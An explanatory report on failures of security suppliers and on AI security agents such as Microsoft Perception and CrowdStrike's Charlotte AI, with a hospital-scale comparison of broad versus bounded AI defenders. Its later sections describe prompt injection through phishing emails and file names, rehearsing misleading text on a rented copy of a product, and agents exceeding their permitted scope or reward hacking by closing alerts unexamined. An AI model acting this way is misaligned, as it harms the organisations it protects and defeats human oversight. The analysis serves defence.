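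Such rules work only while the console is uncompromised. Kaseya's attackers took over the VSA server, so they could have bypassed any limit or approval step it enforced. The client programs would have had to enforce the rule instead, for example by refusing to turn off Microsoft Defender without a signature from a key kept off the server. Technicians would then have one more key to look after, and they might be tempted to store it on the server.

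### Restricting connections

A management server usually needs to communicate with only a few outside addresses, so an administrator can allow those and block the rest. CISA found that firewalls configured this way blocked the SUNBURST backdoor at some organisations.

It might also have hindered the thieves at RSA, who sent the stolen seeds to a hacked server at a hosting company. If the machine that collected seeds from the warehouse had been able to connect only to the systems it served, the thieves would have had to move the data through another computer first, which would have taken time when RSA's investigators were only hours behind them.

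Microsoft now offers a related Windows feature, Zero Trust DNS, which lets a computer look up internet names only through DNS servers the organisation has approved. SUNBURST made its first contact through a DNS lookup. An ordinary DNS server passes on any request, so an approved server would have stopped SUNBURST only if it refused to look up names outside a permitted list. Maintaining that list is manageable for an Orion server but tedious for laptops, whose users visit new websites every day.

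These restrictions can't block the product's own channel. CrowdStrike's faulty rule and the wipe commands at Stryker each came from an address that the customer had to allow. In the Kaseya attack, the attackers connected to the VSA servers from outside, so an MSP would have had to restrict incoming addresses instead.

### Recovery without the failed product

CrowdStrike sent its corrected file through Falcon, but Falcon kept crashing the computers that needed the file. A reliable recovery route has to work without the security product, the console or the usual administrator accounts.

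Microsoft has built one such route into Windows. When a PC repeatedly fails to start, it switches to the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs. With quick machine recovery, which Microsoft released in August 2025, this system can connect to the internet and download a fix. Had this existed in July 2024, a fix could have deleted the faulty file on thousands of laptops while their owners slept. Microsoft would first have had to write and test the fix, but even a day's wait would have been far better than the 2,500 hours of work otherwise needed to repair 10,000 laptops.

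At its release, the feature was on by default only in the Home edition of Windows, whereas Falcon runs mostly on company computers, where an administrator has to turn the feature on. In November 2025 it worked over wired networks, and Microsoft had promised support for company wifi "soon". The feature also gives Microsoft a new way to change a very large number of computers, so a faulty fix could make many of them fail at once. Microsoft has been testing a way for administrators to approve the fixes first.

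Another new option is to return a PC to an earlier state. According to TecnoAndroid's *Windows 11 26H2, il ripristino totale si attiva da solo*, the 2026 version of Windows 11 saves a copy of the whole system every 24 hours and deletes each copy after 72 hours. This is on by default on PCs with at least 200 GB set aside for Windows. A laptop that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage could have been restored to the day before, when it didn't yet have the faulty rule, though its owner would still have needed the BitLocker key. The 72-hour limit is too short to undo an update with a backdoor that waits 12 days before activating.

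These copies are on the same disk as everything else, so a remote wipe would presumably erase them too. Microsoft's cloud rebuild feature can reinstall Windows on an empty machine without a technician's visit, but administrators start it from Intune, and at Stryker they would first have had to remove the attackers from Intune. A company therefore needs some administrator accounts and backups that its normal management system can't access. The backups should also be with a different supplier from the one that manages the computers, or one break-in may compromise both.

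Backups let many of Kaseya's victims recover without waiting for the decryption key. They help less after a theft, because they can't make stolen emails or seeds secret again. RSA's customers needed a second way to log in while they waited for new tokens, and companies that had one could have kept remote access open.

### Remedies and cases compared

The table assumes that each remedy was in place and working before the failure. It includes the comparison of independent builds, which applies to SolarWinds.

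| Remedy | RSA SecurID, 2011 | SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | Kaseya VSA, 2021 | CrowdStrike Falcon, 2024 | Intune at Stryker, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout | No effect | Little effect, because the backdoor waited | Harmful, because it delayed the fix | About 1% of the crashes | No effect |
| Security software in user mode | No effect | No effect | No effect | Falcon crashes, Windows keeps running | No effect |
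| Narrower roles and second approval | Might have slowed the theft | Little effect | No effect once attackers controlled the server | No effect | Might have stopped the wipe |
| Hourly limit on bulk actions | Slower theft of seeds | Little effect | Only if client programs enforced it | No effect | Hundreds of devices at most |
| Public-key login | No store of seeds to steal | Little effect | No effect | No effect | Depends on how attackers got in |
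| Restricted connections | Slower theft of seeds | Backdoor receives no commands | Fewer servers within reach | No effect | No effect |
| Independent recovery | Remote access continues | Can't undo the spying | Faster recovery | Much faster recovery | Faster recovery |
| Comparison of independent builds | No effect | Would probably have exposed the backdoor | No effect | No effect | No effect |

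## AI agents in security work: what access they hold and how they can fail

At the hypothetical company with 10,000 laptops, a person has so far decided which commands the console sends. Security vendors now sell AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through software tools, to make some of these decisions. The agents use the same EDR products and management consoles as the human staff.

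### How an AI agent handles an alert

Suppose that the company's EDR software raises an alert because a program on one laptop is copying passwords. An AI agent built on a language model, which takes in text and produces more text, might handle the alert like this:

1. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, gives it the agent's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the text of the alert.
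2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to search for the same program on other laptops.
3. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the search and passes the result back to the model.
4. After several such rounds, the model produces a verdict and perhaps a request to isolate the laptop from the network.
5. The harness isolates the laptop at once or waits for a person to approve the request.

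The model only produces text, so the agent's tools and the permissions that the harness enforces determine what it can do to the company's computers. Microsoft's September 2026 product page *Project Perception* calls the tools that act on a customer's systems "actuators" because they carry out decisions rather than just recommend actions.

### Microsoft Perception

In July, Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) introduced Project Perception, a system with three teams of agents. Red agents simulate attacks, blue agents detect and sort threats, and green agents fix weaknesses. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) renamed the system Microsoft Perception and announced its general release.

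The defensive ("blue") agents mostly read data and recommend actions. Microsoft says the Triage Agent can now sort about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue, giving a verdict and its reasons for each. The Attack Investigation Agent then works out what the intruder did and recommends a response, such as isolating a device. A customer can set both agents to start automatically, before an analyst opens the alert.

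Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026) describes vulnerability shielding, a feature still in preview that protects a system when no software fix is available yet. It can temporarily change who can reach the system over the network and what permissions they have.

Microsoft says that Perception gives its agents the least privilege they need, logs every action and asks for approval before "critical actions". The September page promised human approval for every "high-impact action". Both terms are vague, and Business Standard reports that each customer's security team decides which actions need approval. One company might therefore require approval before isolating any laptop, while another might let the system isolate office laptops without approval.

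Microsoft's documentation is more precise about an older product, the Phishing Triage Agent. When an employee reports a suspicious email, the agent classifies it without waiting for an analyst. Its listed permissions let it read security data, read the contents and technical details of emails, and manage alerts. None of these permissions would let it isolate a laptop or disable an account.

An agent with little authority can still do damage by being wrong. If it labels a real phishing email harmless and no analyst reviews that decision, the attack continues, and the employee who reported the email may now trust it.

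### Guardian Agents

Companies also use AI agents for work outside security, such as writing software, and those agents can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. On 19 October 2026, Microsoft announced Guardian Agents, an extension of Perception that supervises such agents.

*Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Guardian Agents investigate why an agent has become riskier and "recommend or apply containment measures", while people keep control of objectives and "consequential decisions". The word "apply" suggests that Guardian Agents can contain some agents without a person approving each case. *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* (The Indian Express) likewise describes blue and green agents that respond in real time within policies the security team sets. One possible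 response is to restrict the risky agent while the employee it works for stays logged in.

Hayete Gallot, who runs Microsoft's security business, wrote in the announcement that frontier models, the most capable AI models, "cannot be trusted", whoever makes them. That is an awkward claim for a company selling AI agents as supervisors. Microsoft's answer is to keep the controls on an agent's access and actions outside the model. Nadim Abdo, another Microsoft executive, wrote that they must be "where the model cannot bypass or tamper with them", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*. If the harness blocks every agent from erasing a laptop, a bad decision by a Guardian Agent can't erase one either. But Microsoft also wants Guardian Agents to judge whether an unusual but permitted action is sensible, which a fixed rule can't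 do.

Microsoft's discovery tools will recognise 60 types of agent running on employees' computers, up from 25. Some of the new controls were still in limited preview in November.

### CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI

CrowdStrike's AI product works with Falcon, the software that crashed millions of computers in 2024. CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI* states that the product takes no automated response actions by default, and that the agents supplied with it only provide information, summaries and recommendations. An authorised member of the customer's security team must configure any action that would change the customer's systems, and chooses whether it runs automatically or waits for approval.

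The same customer can remove the human check altogether, because CrowdStrike offers a range of settings for each automated procedure, up to "fully autonomous execution". Its chief executive, George Kurtz, has promoted the product as one that "responds autonomously within expert-defined guardrails". His description is consistent with the cautious default, but it reflects how CrowdStrike hopes customers will use the product more than its default settings.

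| System | Can run without approval of each case | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Perception | Sorting alerts, investigating, recommending a response | "High-impact" or "critical" actions, as the customer defines them |
| Microsoft Guardian Agents | Supervising other agents and, apparently, some containment | "Consequential decisions" |
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | Information, summaries and recommendations, plus any action the customer has set to run alone | Any other action the customer has configured |

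CrowdStrike claims that Charlotte AI sorts alerts with more than 98% accuracy, measured by how often its verdicts match those of the company's own analysts. This figure doesn't measure how many real attacks the agent missed, which a customer needs to know. Harmless alerts usually outnumber real attacks. If only one alert in 100 were a real attack, a program that called every alert harmless would agree with correct analysts 99% of the time while missing every attack.

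Suppliers' main argument for letting agents act alone is speed. CrowdStrike says the fastest criminal intruders it saw in 2025 moved from the first machine they entered to another in 27 seconds. Microsoft describes a phishing campaign that grew from 10 targeted users to 3,000 in 85 minutes; a similar campaign a year earlier took about two weeks. Both companies profit from this argument. An analyst who takes ten minutes to approve isolating a machine would be too late to keep the fastest intruders from reaching a second one, but could still stop most of the phishing campaign.

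### Agents that borrow an employee's permissions

The Phishing Triage Agent works "in the context of" an employee's account that the company connects to it. This is convenient because the account already has permissions, but if an administrator connects her own account, the agent could have more access than its job requires. Microsoft lets customers create a separate identity for some of its other agents.

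Borrowed permissions seem to be a common problem with AI agents in general. Zeki Turedi of CrowdStrike said in ITPro's *AI agents could make living off the land attacks ‘much more dangerous’* that organisations give agents "the full privilege of the human user". CrowdStrike sells protection against the resulting risk, but Michael Scott, head of security at the data company Immuta, also says he often sees excessive permissions where agents use employees' credentials (Zorz, 2026, *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*). He recommends trusting an agent less than the person it works for and removing its access when the task is done.

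Shared accounts also make an intruder harder to spot. Lockheed Martin's security team noticed the intruders in 2011 because one employee's account kept trying to open things it had no permission to use. An AI agent that shares an employee's account may routinely try unfamiliar files for legitimate reasons, which could make an intruder's attempts less noticeable. ITPro reports that in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, 68% of respondents said they couldn't accurately tell agents' activity from people's.

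### The four points of failure in an AI agent

Each point at which the five historical cases went wrong has a counterpart in an AI agent.

| Point of failure | Counterpart in an AI agent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's build system | Model weights, standing instructions and connected tools | Someone tampers with one of them before the customer receives it |
| Supplier's secrets | Access tokens for the customer's systems | A thief uses the tokens without the agent |
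| Management console | The agent's permission to use its tools | An intruder directs the agent, or changes what it may do |
| Faulty update | A new model or a changed policy | Every customer's agent starts making the same mistake |

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. SolarWinds now builds its software in separate environments and compares the results to detect tampering, but this check works badly for weights because training involves random choices, so two untampered runs on the same data usually produce different numbers. Engineers also can't find a hidden behaviour by reading the weights, the way they might find a backdoor in source code. A valid signature doesn't rule out tampering before signing, as the SolarWinds case showed.

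Instructions and tools are easier to inspect because they are ordinary text and code, but there can be many of them, from many companies. CrowdStrike lets customers build agents on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA or on their own model, and connect other companies' tools and agents. Perception has more than 500 connectors to other providers. A company that has carefully checked its security supplier may know nothing about the maker of a tool its agent regularly uses.

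An access token is a digital credential that lets a program use a service without entering a password each time. An agent that investigates across email, laptops and cloud services needs access to all of them, which makes the place where it stores its tokens a valuable target. An attacker who copies a token may be able to use it directly, bypassing the agent's instructions and any approval step in the software that runs the agent.

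A company can cancel a stolen access token within minutes of discovering the theft, which was not possible with the seeds sealed inside RSA's tokens. Microsoft also offers permissions that cover one task and expire after a set time. These measures help, but an hour was long enough to erase thousands of devices at Stryker.

**Tool permissions.** An intruder who can direct an agent can do whatever its tools allow, just as one who controls a console can do whatever the client programs will carry out. The intruder may also target the account that configures the agent. With Charlotte AI, for example, someone using that account might be able to set an action to run without approval. Removing an approval step should therefore require more than one person.

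**A changed model or policy.** In the 2024 outage, crashes revealed the fault. An AI agent switched to a worse model keeps running and producing fluent explanations, so the crash counts that suppliers watch during a staged rollout may look normal.

A supplier can instead run the new model on several thousand old alerts and compare its decisions with the previous model's. It should then watch what the agent does at the first customers to receive the new model. If an agent that usually isolates five of a company's laptops a day isolates 200, the cause is either an attack or a bad change. A fall from five to none deserves the same attention, although it causes no complaints. CrowdStrike keeps a history of each agent's versions and lets customers return to an earlier one. Returning to an earlier version should quickly undo a bad change to the agent's instructions, but it may not help if the model's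 maker has changed or withdrawn the model that version used.

### Instructions hidden in the data

Falcon's driver treats detection content only as data, but a language model has no equally firm barrier between data and instructions. It receives both as text and has to infer from that text what to do. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into a document or web page that an agent will read, a technique called prompt injection.

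Microsoft says that AI agents running on employees' computers "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions", and that a single planted instruction can cause an agent to leak data, change code or run harmful commands. The statement appears in the documentation for a Microsoft product that guards against such attacks, so the company has a commercial interest in making it. But the admission also applies to Microsoft's own coding assistants, and security agents rely on the same kind of model.

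Security agents are especially exposed because their job is to examine what attackers leave behind. An attacker writes every word of a phishing email, and the Phishing Triage Agent reads it when an employee reports it. An intruder can also choose the names of his files, and even a failed login may leave a record of whatever he typed as the username. The company can't keep such text away from the agent without making it useless.

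At Stryker, the attackers needed an administrator's account to send the wipe commands. An attacker who could mislead an agent with a planted instruction might get a command sent without logging in to anything. The harm would depend on the agent's tools. The Phishing Triage Agent might mark a dangerous email as safe. An agent that can isolate machines might take a hospital's servers off the network, or leave an infected machine connected.

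CrowdStrike told ITPro that attackers had exploited legitimate AI tools at dozens of organisations to generate malicious commands and steal data. CrowdStrike's account is good evidence that criminals are interested in this kind of attack, but the tools were chatbots and assistants, so it is a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a security agent with approval steps.

Planted instructions could be a problem even if they rarely work. Suppose one works once in 1,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who got it in front of agents 3,000 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

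Failures of AI security agents at different customers probably wouldn't be independent. If thousands of customers' agents use the same model with similar instructions, text that misleads one agent will probably mislead many others. An attacker could therefore rent the product and test text on that copy until it worked before sending it to the real targets. This wouldn't require breaking into the supplier.

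Human approval of an agent's actions helps only if the approver has evidence that doesn't come from the agent. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary of an email is relying on text that the email's author may have influenced. Checking the email itself and the laptop's activity records is safer, at least before approving a drastic action, but it takes up time that the customer bought the agent to save.

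*Project Perception Is in Public Preview. Now Comes the Evidence Test* (United Nations University, August 2026) credits Microsoft with documenting its approval steps, permissions and audit records. Users can also reject a recommendation, suggest an alternative or stop the agent's session. But Microsoft had published no record of how these controls perform when an agent is wrong or under an attacker's influence, which was understandable because the preview had opened only days earlier. Microsoft advertised a score of about 96% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on real software flaws. The score indicates technical skill, but a system that is very good at analysing flaws can still follow an instruction in a phishing email.

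### Mistakes that look reasonable

A simple bounds check would have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty rule from crashing computers. No similar test exists for an AI agent's decision to isolate a particular server, because whether that decision is right depends on what is happening at the company.

Suppose a technician installs an urgent fix on 400 laptops on a Saturday night. A new program appears on each one, runs with high privileges and changes security settings while nobody is at the keyboard. The Kaseya attack began in much the same way, so an AI agent might conclude that the fix is ransomware, isolate all 400 laptops and write a clear, well-argued report. It would have permission for each isolation, and every command would be valid. A human analyst could make the same mistake, but might phone the technician first, and would probably get a call from someone before isolating all 400.

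Isolating a laptop is easier to undo than wiping it. The laptop usually keeps its connection to the security product, so an administrator can release it from the console. Even so, losing access to patient records for two hours may be serious for a hospital. UNU advises customers to test how they would reverse a wrong action before they rely on the system.

Fixed limits can contain such mistakes even if nothing detects them. The company could require human approval for more than 20 isolations an hour, or for isolating any server on a list. A rate limit is harder to set for isolations than for remote wipes, because a company under attack may need hundreds of isolations at once. If the 400 laptops really had ransomware, the agent could isolate only 20 of them in the first hour unless someone woke up and approved the other 380.

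An agent may also use its permissions in ways that nobody foresaw. In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the model evaluator METR reported that AI agents had exceeded their permitted scope during tests. Gallot attributes such behaviour partly to training that rewards results. Such training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers intended. For instance, a security agent judged by the number of open alerts could close alerts without investigating them.

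Scott told Zorz that agents can complete tasks in ways that nobody anticipated when granting their permissions. An administrator reviewing those permissions therefore has to consider every action they allow, including ones that no sensible employee would take. The list of possible actions is short for the Phishing Triage Agent but very long for an agent that can change network access, disable accounts and isolate servers throughout a company, and it grows with each new tool the company connects.

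## One broad AI defender or several bounded ones: how far the comparison goes

Each AI security agent now on sale works for one customer, which decides what the agent may do without approval. A broad-authority defensive AI would have standing permission to inspect, block and isolate machines at thousands of organisations without waiting for anyone there to agree.

### The case for a broad defender

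If such an AI detected an intruder at a hospital at 2 a.m., it could isolate the infected machines, work out which flaw the intruder used and block the same route at every other hospital it protects. Today a supplier can send out new detection content quickly, but each hospital's own staff, who may be asleep, have to decide what else to do. The AI could also recognise a campaign that no single victim can see, as in the Kaseya attack, where each MSP could watch only its own server.

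Attackers' use of AI strengthens the case. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, told a conference on 1 September 2026 that attacks now run as fast as an AI model can produce its output. "There's actually no time at all to deal with these attacks," he said, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*. Weeks earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In the same article, Sam Rubin of Unit 42, which investigates break-ins for Palo Alto Networks, described an intruder whose AI tools exploited 50 flaws and attack paths in one organisation within 10 hours. He thought human attackers would have needed a couple of weeks.

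A defender that needs permission at every step may lose if attackers can find a new way in before a technician reads the first alert. Many organisations also have no technician on duty.

### Advanced AI as many services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described "comprehensive AI services", in which general ability comes from many systems that each perform a defined task, including the task of developing new services. He was arguing against a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single agent that improves itself and pursues broad goals in the world. In his model, a translation service might know a great deal about history and chemistry, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. Each service has limited resources and a short-term goal, according to a summary in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019).

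Drexler discusses security at length, though he focuses mostly on preventing a superintelligent agent from taking over the world by physical means. He imagines "impartial, genuinely defensive security services". AI systems would first compete as attackers and defenders in simulations that favour the attackers. The defences that survived would then be deployed before any threat appeared, with far more resources than an attacker could gather, and would monitor for dangerous physical capabilities.

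He also separates tactical decisions from strategic ones. A missile defence system has to react faster than a person can, so competition favours handing such decisions to AI. Strategic decisions depend more on quality than speed, and an AI that can make excellent decisions can also give people excellent options to choose from. People can approve a fast response in advance. A hospital's managers could decide that any laptop caught copying passwords loses its network connection at once, but keep the decision to disconnect the whole hospital for themselves.

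He thinks the alternative of one AI in control of everything would face several difficulties. Nobody could define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or build a system that everyone would trust with them, and powerful opponents would try to stop it. A cyber defender doesn't need a complete theory of human values, but people would still have to trust it, and few governments would let a foreign company's AI shut down their hospitals' computers.

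But the services in Drexler's model need not be small or local. His security services might watch the whole world, and he says automated AI development is compatible with strong centralisation. CrowdStrike's detection content had a narrow, well-defined task and still crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024. For the five cases, a service should count as bounded only if it has limited permissions and reach as well as a defined task.

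Those limits may also erode. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the worry that competing organisations may be unable to resist giving specialised tools more general abilities, because this makes the tools more useful. Drexler himself sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services could develop risky agent-like behaviour. Customers can already switch off the human check in Charlotte AI.

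### The argument from the cases

The argument against a single broad defender has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Effective defence needs deep access to the machines it protects.
2. One defender for many networks gives that access wide reach.
3. Intruders sometimes subvert suppliers and administrators, and both sometimes make mistakes.
4. Therefore, a single broad defender will sometimes fail everywhere at once.

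The third premise has the best support, because all five cases are examples of it. The first premise is true of blocking a program or isolating a machine, but less true of detecting an attack or recommending a response, which mostly require permission to read data. An organisation can therefore give deep access to one part of its defences and withhold it from the rest.

The cases support only a weaker conclusion, that a failure can spread as far as the defender's updates and commands do unless something outside the defender stops it. The SolarWinds and Kaseya attackers harmed only a small share of the organisations they could have reached. Of the five failures, only CrowdStrike's came close to reaching everyone it could.

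An AI defender could also fail by choosing a bad action. None of the five products chose its own actions, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often an AI would choose badly.

### Famous failures and uncounted successes

People remember these five cases because they went badly wrong. Nobody has counted the attacks that the same kinds of product stopped, so the cases can't show whether a broad defender would do more harm than good. CrowdStrike released thousands of content updates a year, and only one caused a worldwide outage.

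The missing evidence could also make these products look safer than they are. SUNBURST stayed hidden for months until a victim with exceptional investigators found it, and other backdoors may still be undiscovered.

A fair test would follow similar organisations for years, some with a shared defender that has wide powers and some without one, and record the break-ins, the outages and their costs. Marsh's insurance data come closest, but they measure how many machines had EDR, not how far one defender's authority extended.

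The objection therefore undermines any claim about how often these failures happen. It weakens the account of how they spread much less, since one example is enough to prove that a route exists. An organisation doesn't need to know how often intruders steal administrator accounts to see that a limit on mass wipes is worth a small inconvenience.

### How fast attackers really move

Security companies usually measure an intruder's speed by breakout time, the time from entering a network to moving on to a second machine. CrowdStrike measured an average of 29 minutes in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds, according to Cybersecurity Dive. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest case of four minutes. Both companies sell fast responses to attacks, but their averages agree fairly well. Half an hour is long enough for someone on duty to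 approve an isolation, but not for a technician to be woken and drive to work.

In some attacks, one criminal group breaks in and hands over its access to another. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on break-ins the company investigated, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But only 9% of the 2025 investigations involved a hand-off, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The first group now often installs the second group's malware itself, so the drop mostly reflects a change in how criminals divide their work.

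Other intruders are getting slower, or at least harder to find. Mandiant reports that the median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans working in IT jobs. Responding faster doesn't help against such intruders until someone notices them.

Automation probably saves time. SecurityBrief UK reports ReliaQuest's claim that organisations using it can contain a threat within four minutes, while manual work takes up to 16 hours on average. This compares what automation can achieve with what people typically achieve, so the real gap is likely to be smaller.

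These figures are better evidence for automatic action than for giving one AI wide reach. A program at the hospital can isolate a laptop as quickly as a central AI can, and it doesn't need a connection to the AI's supplier.

The strongest case for giving a defender wide reach is an attack that spreads through a shared product. In the two hours before the Kaseya attackers' ransomware began encrypting files, a defender that could cancel the attackers' task at every MSP might have saved most of the victims. It would have needed wide reach but very little authority, only the power to pause one product's tasks, perhaps for an hour. A mistaken pause would have delayed some software installations.

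### An AI that checks updates before release

A capable AI might have prevented some of these failures at the source by noticing the mismatch behind the CrowdStrike outage or the extra code in the finished Orion program.

This is a good reason to use AI, but the AI would need only to read the supplier's code and hold back a release. It would not need authority over any customer's machine. It also would not have helped at Stryker, where the harm came from valid commands sent by the attackers, not from an update.

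The checker should also differ from the system it checks, or it may make the same mistakes, as CrowdStrike's validator did. Language models have a similar weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models grade other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. If a grader had chosen the same wrong answer itself, it marked that answer correct. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A broad AI that reviewed its own updates could easily approve its own mistakes.

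### Separate services on the same model

Dividing the work among several services offers little protection if they all fail together. Services from different companies may run on the same language model in the same company's cloud. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this danger "monoculture collapse", in which agents meant to back each other up fail on the same inputs.

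Running bounded defenders on different models helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four possible answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In a larger set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with more possible answers, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This is worrying because customers will want the most accurate models.

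*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The models may have seen some of the answers in training, which could distort the result. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) found that deliberate attacks can also exploit weaknesses that models share, particularly models trained on the outputs of a common parent.

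These percentages come from exam questions and forecasts, so they don't carry over directly to security alerts. But even moderate dependence between services' mistakes matters. Suppose each of two services wrongly approves isolating 5% of harmless updates. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of harmless updates. If the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both will be wrong on 2.5%, or ten times as many.

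Drexler argued that AI systems with different knowledge, histories and roles would find it hard to collude in deceiving people. That may be right, but two services can misjudge the same update for the same reason without colluding.

Communication between services can also recreate the problem. *Hephaestus* (2026) proposes large populations of bounded defensive agents, spread across network boundaries, that share what they learn and update their own routines. Losing one agent would do little harm, but a bad lesson could spread between agents the way a faulty rule spreads through an update channel, and perhaps no supplier would have tested the lesson first.

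The best protection against a mistake that several models share is a safeguard that doesn't use a model. For example, a fixed rule against isolating more than 20 machines without approval applies however persuasive a model's reasoning is.

### A prototype with fixed limits

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) built a defence of this kind in *PocketAgents*. An AI agent investigates an alert with a limited number of database searches and writes a report in a set format. Ordinary software then checks the report against a file that lists the permitted actions. If the format is wrong or the action is not on the list, the software takes no action and records why.

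The 18 trials used a simulated company network and an attack modelled on the ransomware group DarkSide. In 13 trials, the software accepted the agent's report, blocked the attacker's connection and contained the attack. It rejected four reports because of their format, and in the last trial the agent decided not to act.

The five trials without a block show the drawback of this design, because rejecting a report protects the network from a bad command but leaves the attacker connected. Barbieri and colleagues did not measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic or test attacks that plant instructions in the data. Such an attack could mislead an agent, but only into requesting a permitted action. The prototype did not check that the target appeared in the agent's evidence before acting, so a misled agent might have blocked the wrong address.

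### A false alarm at 1,000 hospitals

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 hospitals each have 1,000 machines. One night, a medical software company sends a genuine update to 200 machines at every hospital. The update changes many files quickly, and the hospitals' AI defences mistake it for ransomware.

In the first design, one AI is allowed to isolate any machine, and it isolates all 200,000 within a minute. Hospital staff have to find out what happened and persuade the AI's supplier that the isolation was a mistake. The machines are back on the network after 90 minutes.

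In the second design, each hospital has three separate services:

- A detection service reads activity records and raises alarms.
- A recommendation service examines the evidence and proposes a response.
- An action service, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, isolates up to 20 machines per alarm. Anything more needs approval from someone on duty at the hospital, who decides within 15 minutes.

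The detection and recommendation services use the same model as the broad AI, so they make the same mistake at every hospital. At 950 hospitals, the person on duty recognises the update and releases the 20 machines after 15 minutes. At the other 50, the person on duty approves the remaining 180 isolations, and all 200 machines stay isolated until the 90 minutes are up.

| | One broad AI | Separate services with local limits |
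|---|---|---|
| Machines isolated in the first minute | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Machines isolated in total | 200,000 | 29,000 |
| Working time lost, in machine-hours | 300,000 | 17,500 |
| Delay in isolating the other 180 machines at a hospital | None | 15 minutes |

The separate services cause about one-seventeenth as much lost working time as the broad AI. Even if the broad AI's supplier corrected the mistake in 15 minutes instead of 90, the broad AI would still cause 50,000 lost machine-hours, almost three times as many as the separate services.

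The 15-minute wait for approval gives real ransomware time to spread. Suppose that each infected machine still on the network infects another every 30 minutes. The hospital's 180 such machines would infect about 90 more during the wait. If each takes 24 hours to rebuild, every hospital attacked loses another 2,160 machine-hours. Local limits save 282,500 machine-hours in a false alarm that affects all 1,000 hospitals, so they save more time than they lose if fewer than about 131 hospitals suffer an attack this large for each such false alarm. Attacks caught on 20 machines or fewer don't count towards the 131, because the action service isolates those machines at once.

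The result depends heavily on having someone on duty to give approval. If approval took 16 hours, the ransomware would infect the hospital's other 800 machines in a little over an hour, and the break-even point would fall from 131 hospitals to about 14. A small hospital with nobody on duty at night might reasonably choose a higher limit or pay an outside service to make the decision.

### What matters more than the label

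The broad AI could follow the same rule of 20 machines per hospital, and would then do no more damage in the false alarm than the separate services. CrowdStrike's detection content fits the description of a bounded service fairly well. The label "agent" or "service" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a system is. Its authority, reach, speed, reversibility and independence are better guides, and changing the hospital example shows how much each one matters.

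How much authority an AI has should depend partly on how easily its actions can be reversed. If the AI had permission to wipe machines and each took 24 hours to rebuild, the false alarm would cause 4.8 million machine-hours of downtime, 16 times as much as isolation. A hospital can reasonably let an AI isolate an office laptop without approval but require two people to approve a wipe.

Limiting each AI to fewer hospitals does not necessarily reduce the average loss. If ten AIs each protected 100 hospitals, a false alarm would lead to the loss of only 30,000 machine-hours, but there would be ten times as many false alarms if each AI made mistakes as often as the single AI. The benefit is that the other 900 hospitals could take patients while 100 were disrupted.

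Speed is most dangerous when the system acts much faster than anyone can correct it. The broad AI isolated the machines in one minute, but people took 90 minutes to reconnect them. Letting each hospital release its own machines would shorten the outage without slowing the response to a real attack, but an intruder who took over the hospital's console could then release infected machines.

Independence is the hardest property to check from outside. The person on duty was right at 95% of the hospitals because she could look up which updates were due that night. If she had only the AI's report and was right half the time, the separate services would lose 130,000 machine-hours instead of 17,500. It also matters who can change the rules, because a limit of 20 machines doesn't constrain a defender that can raise it.
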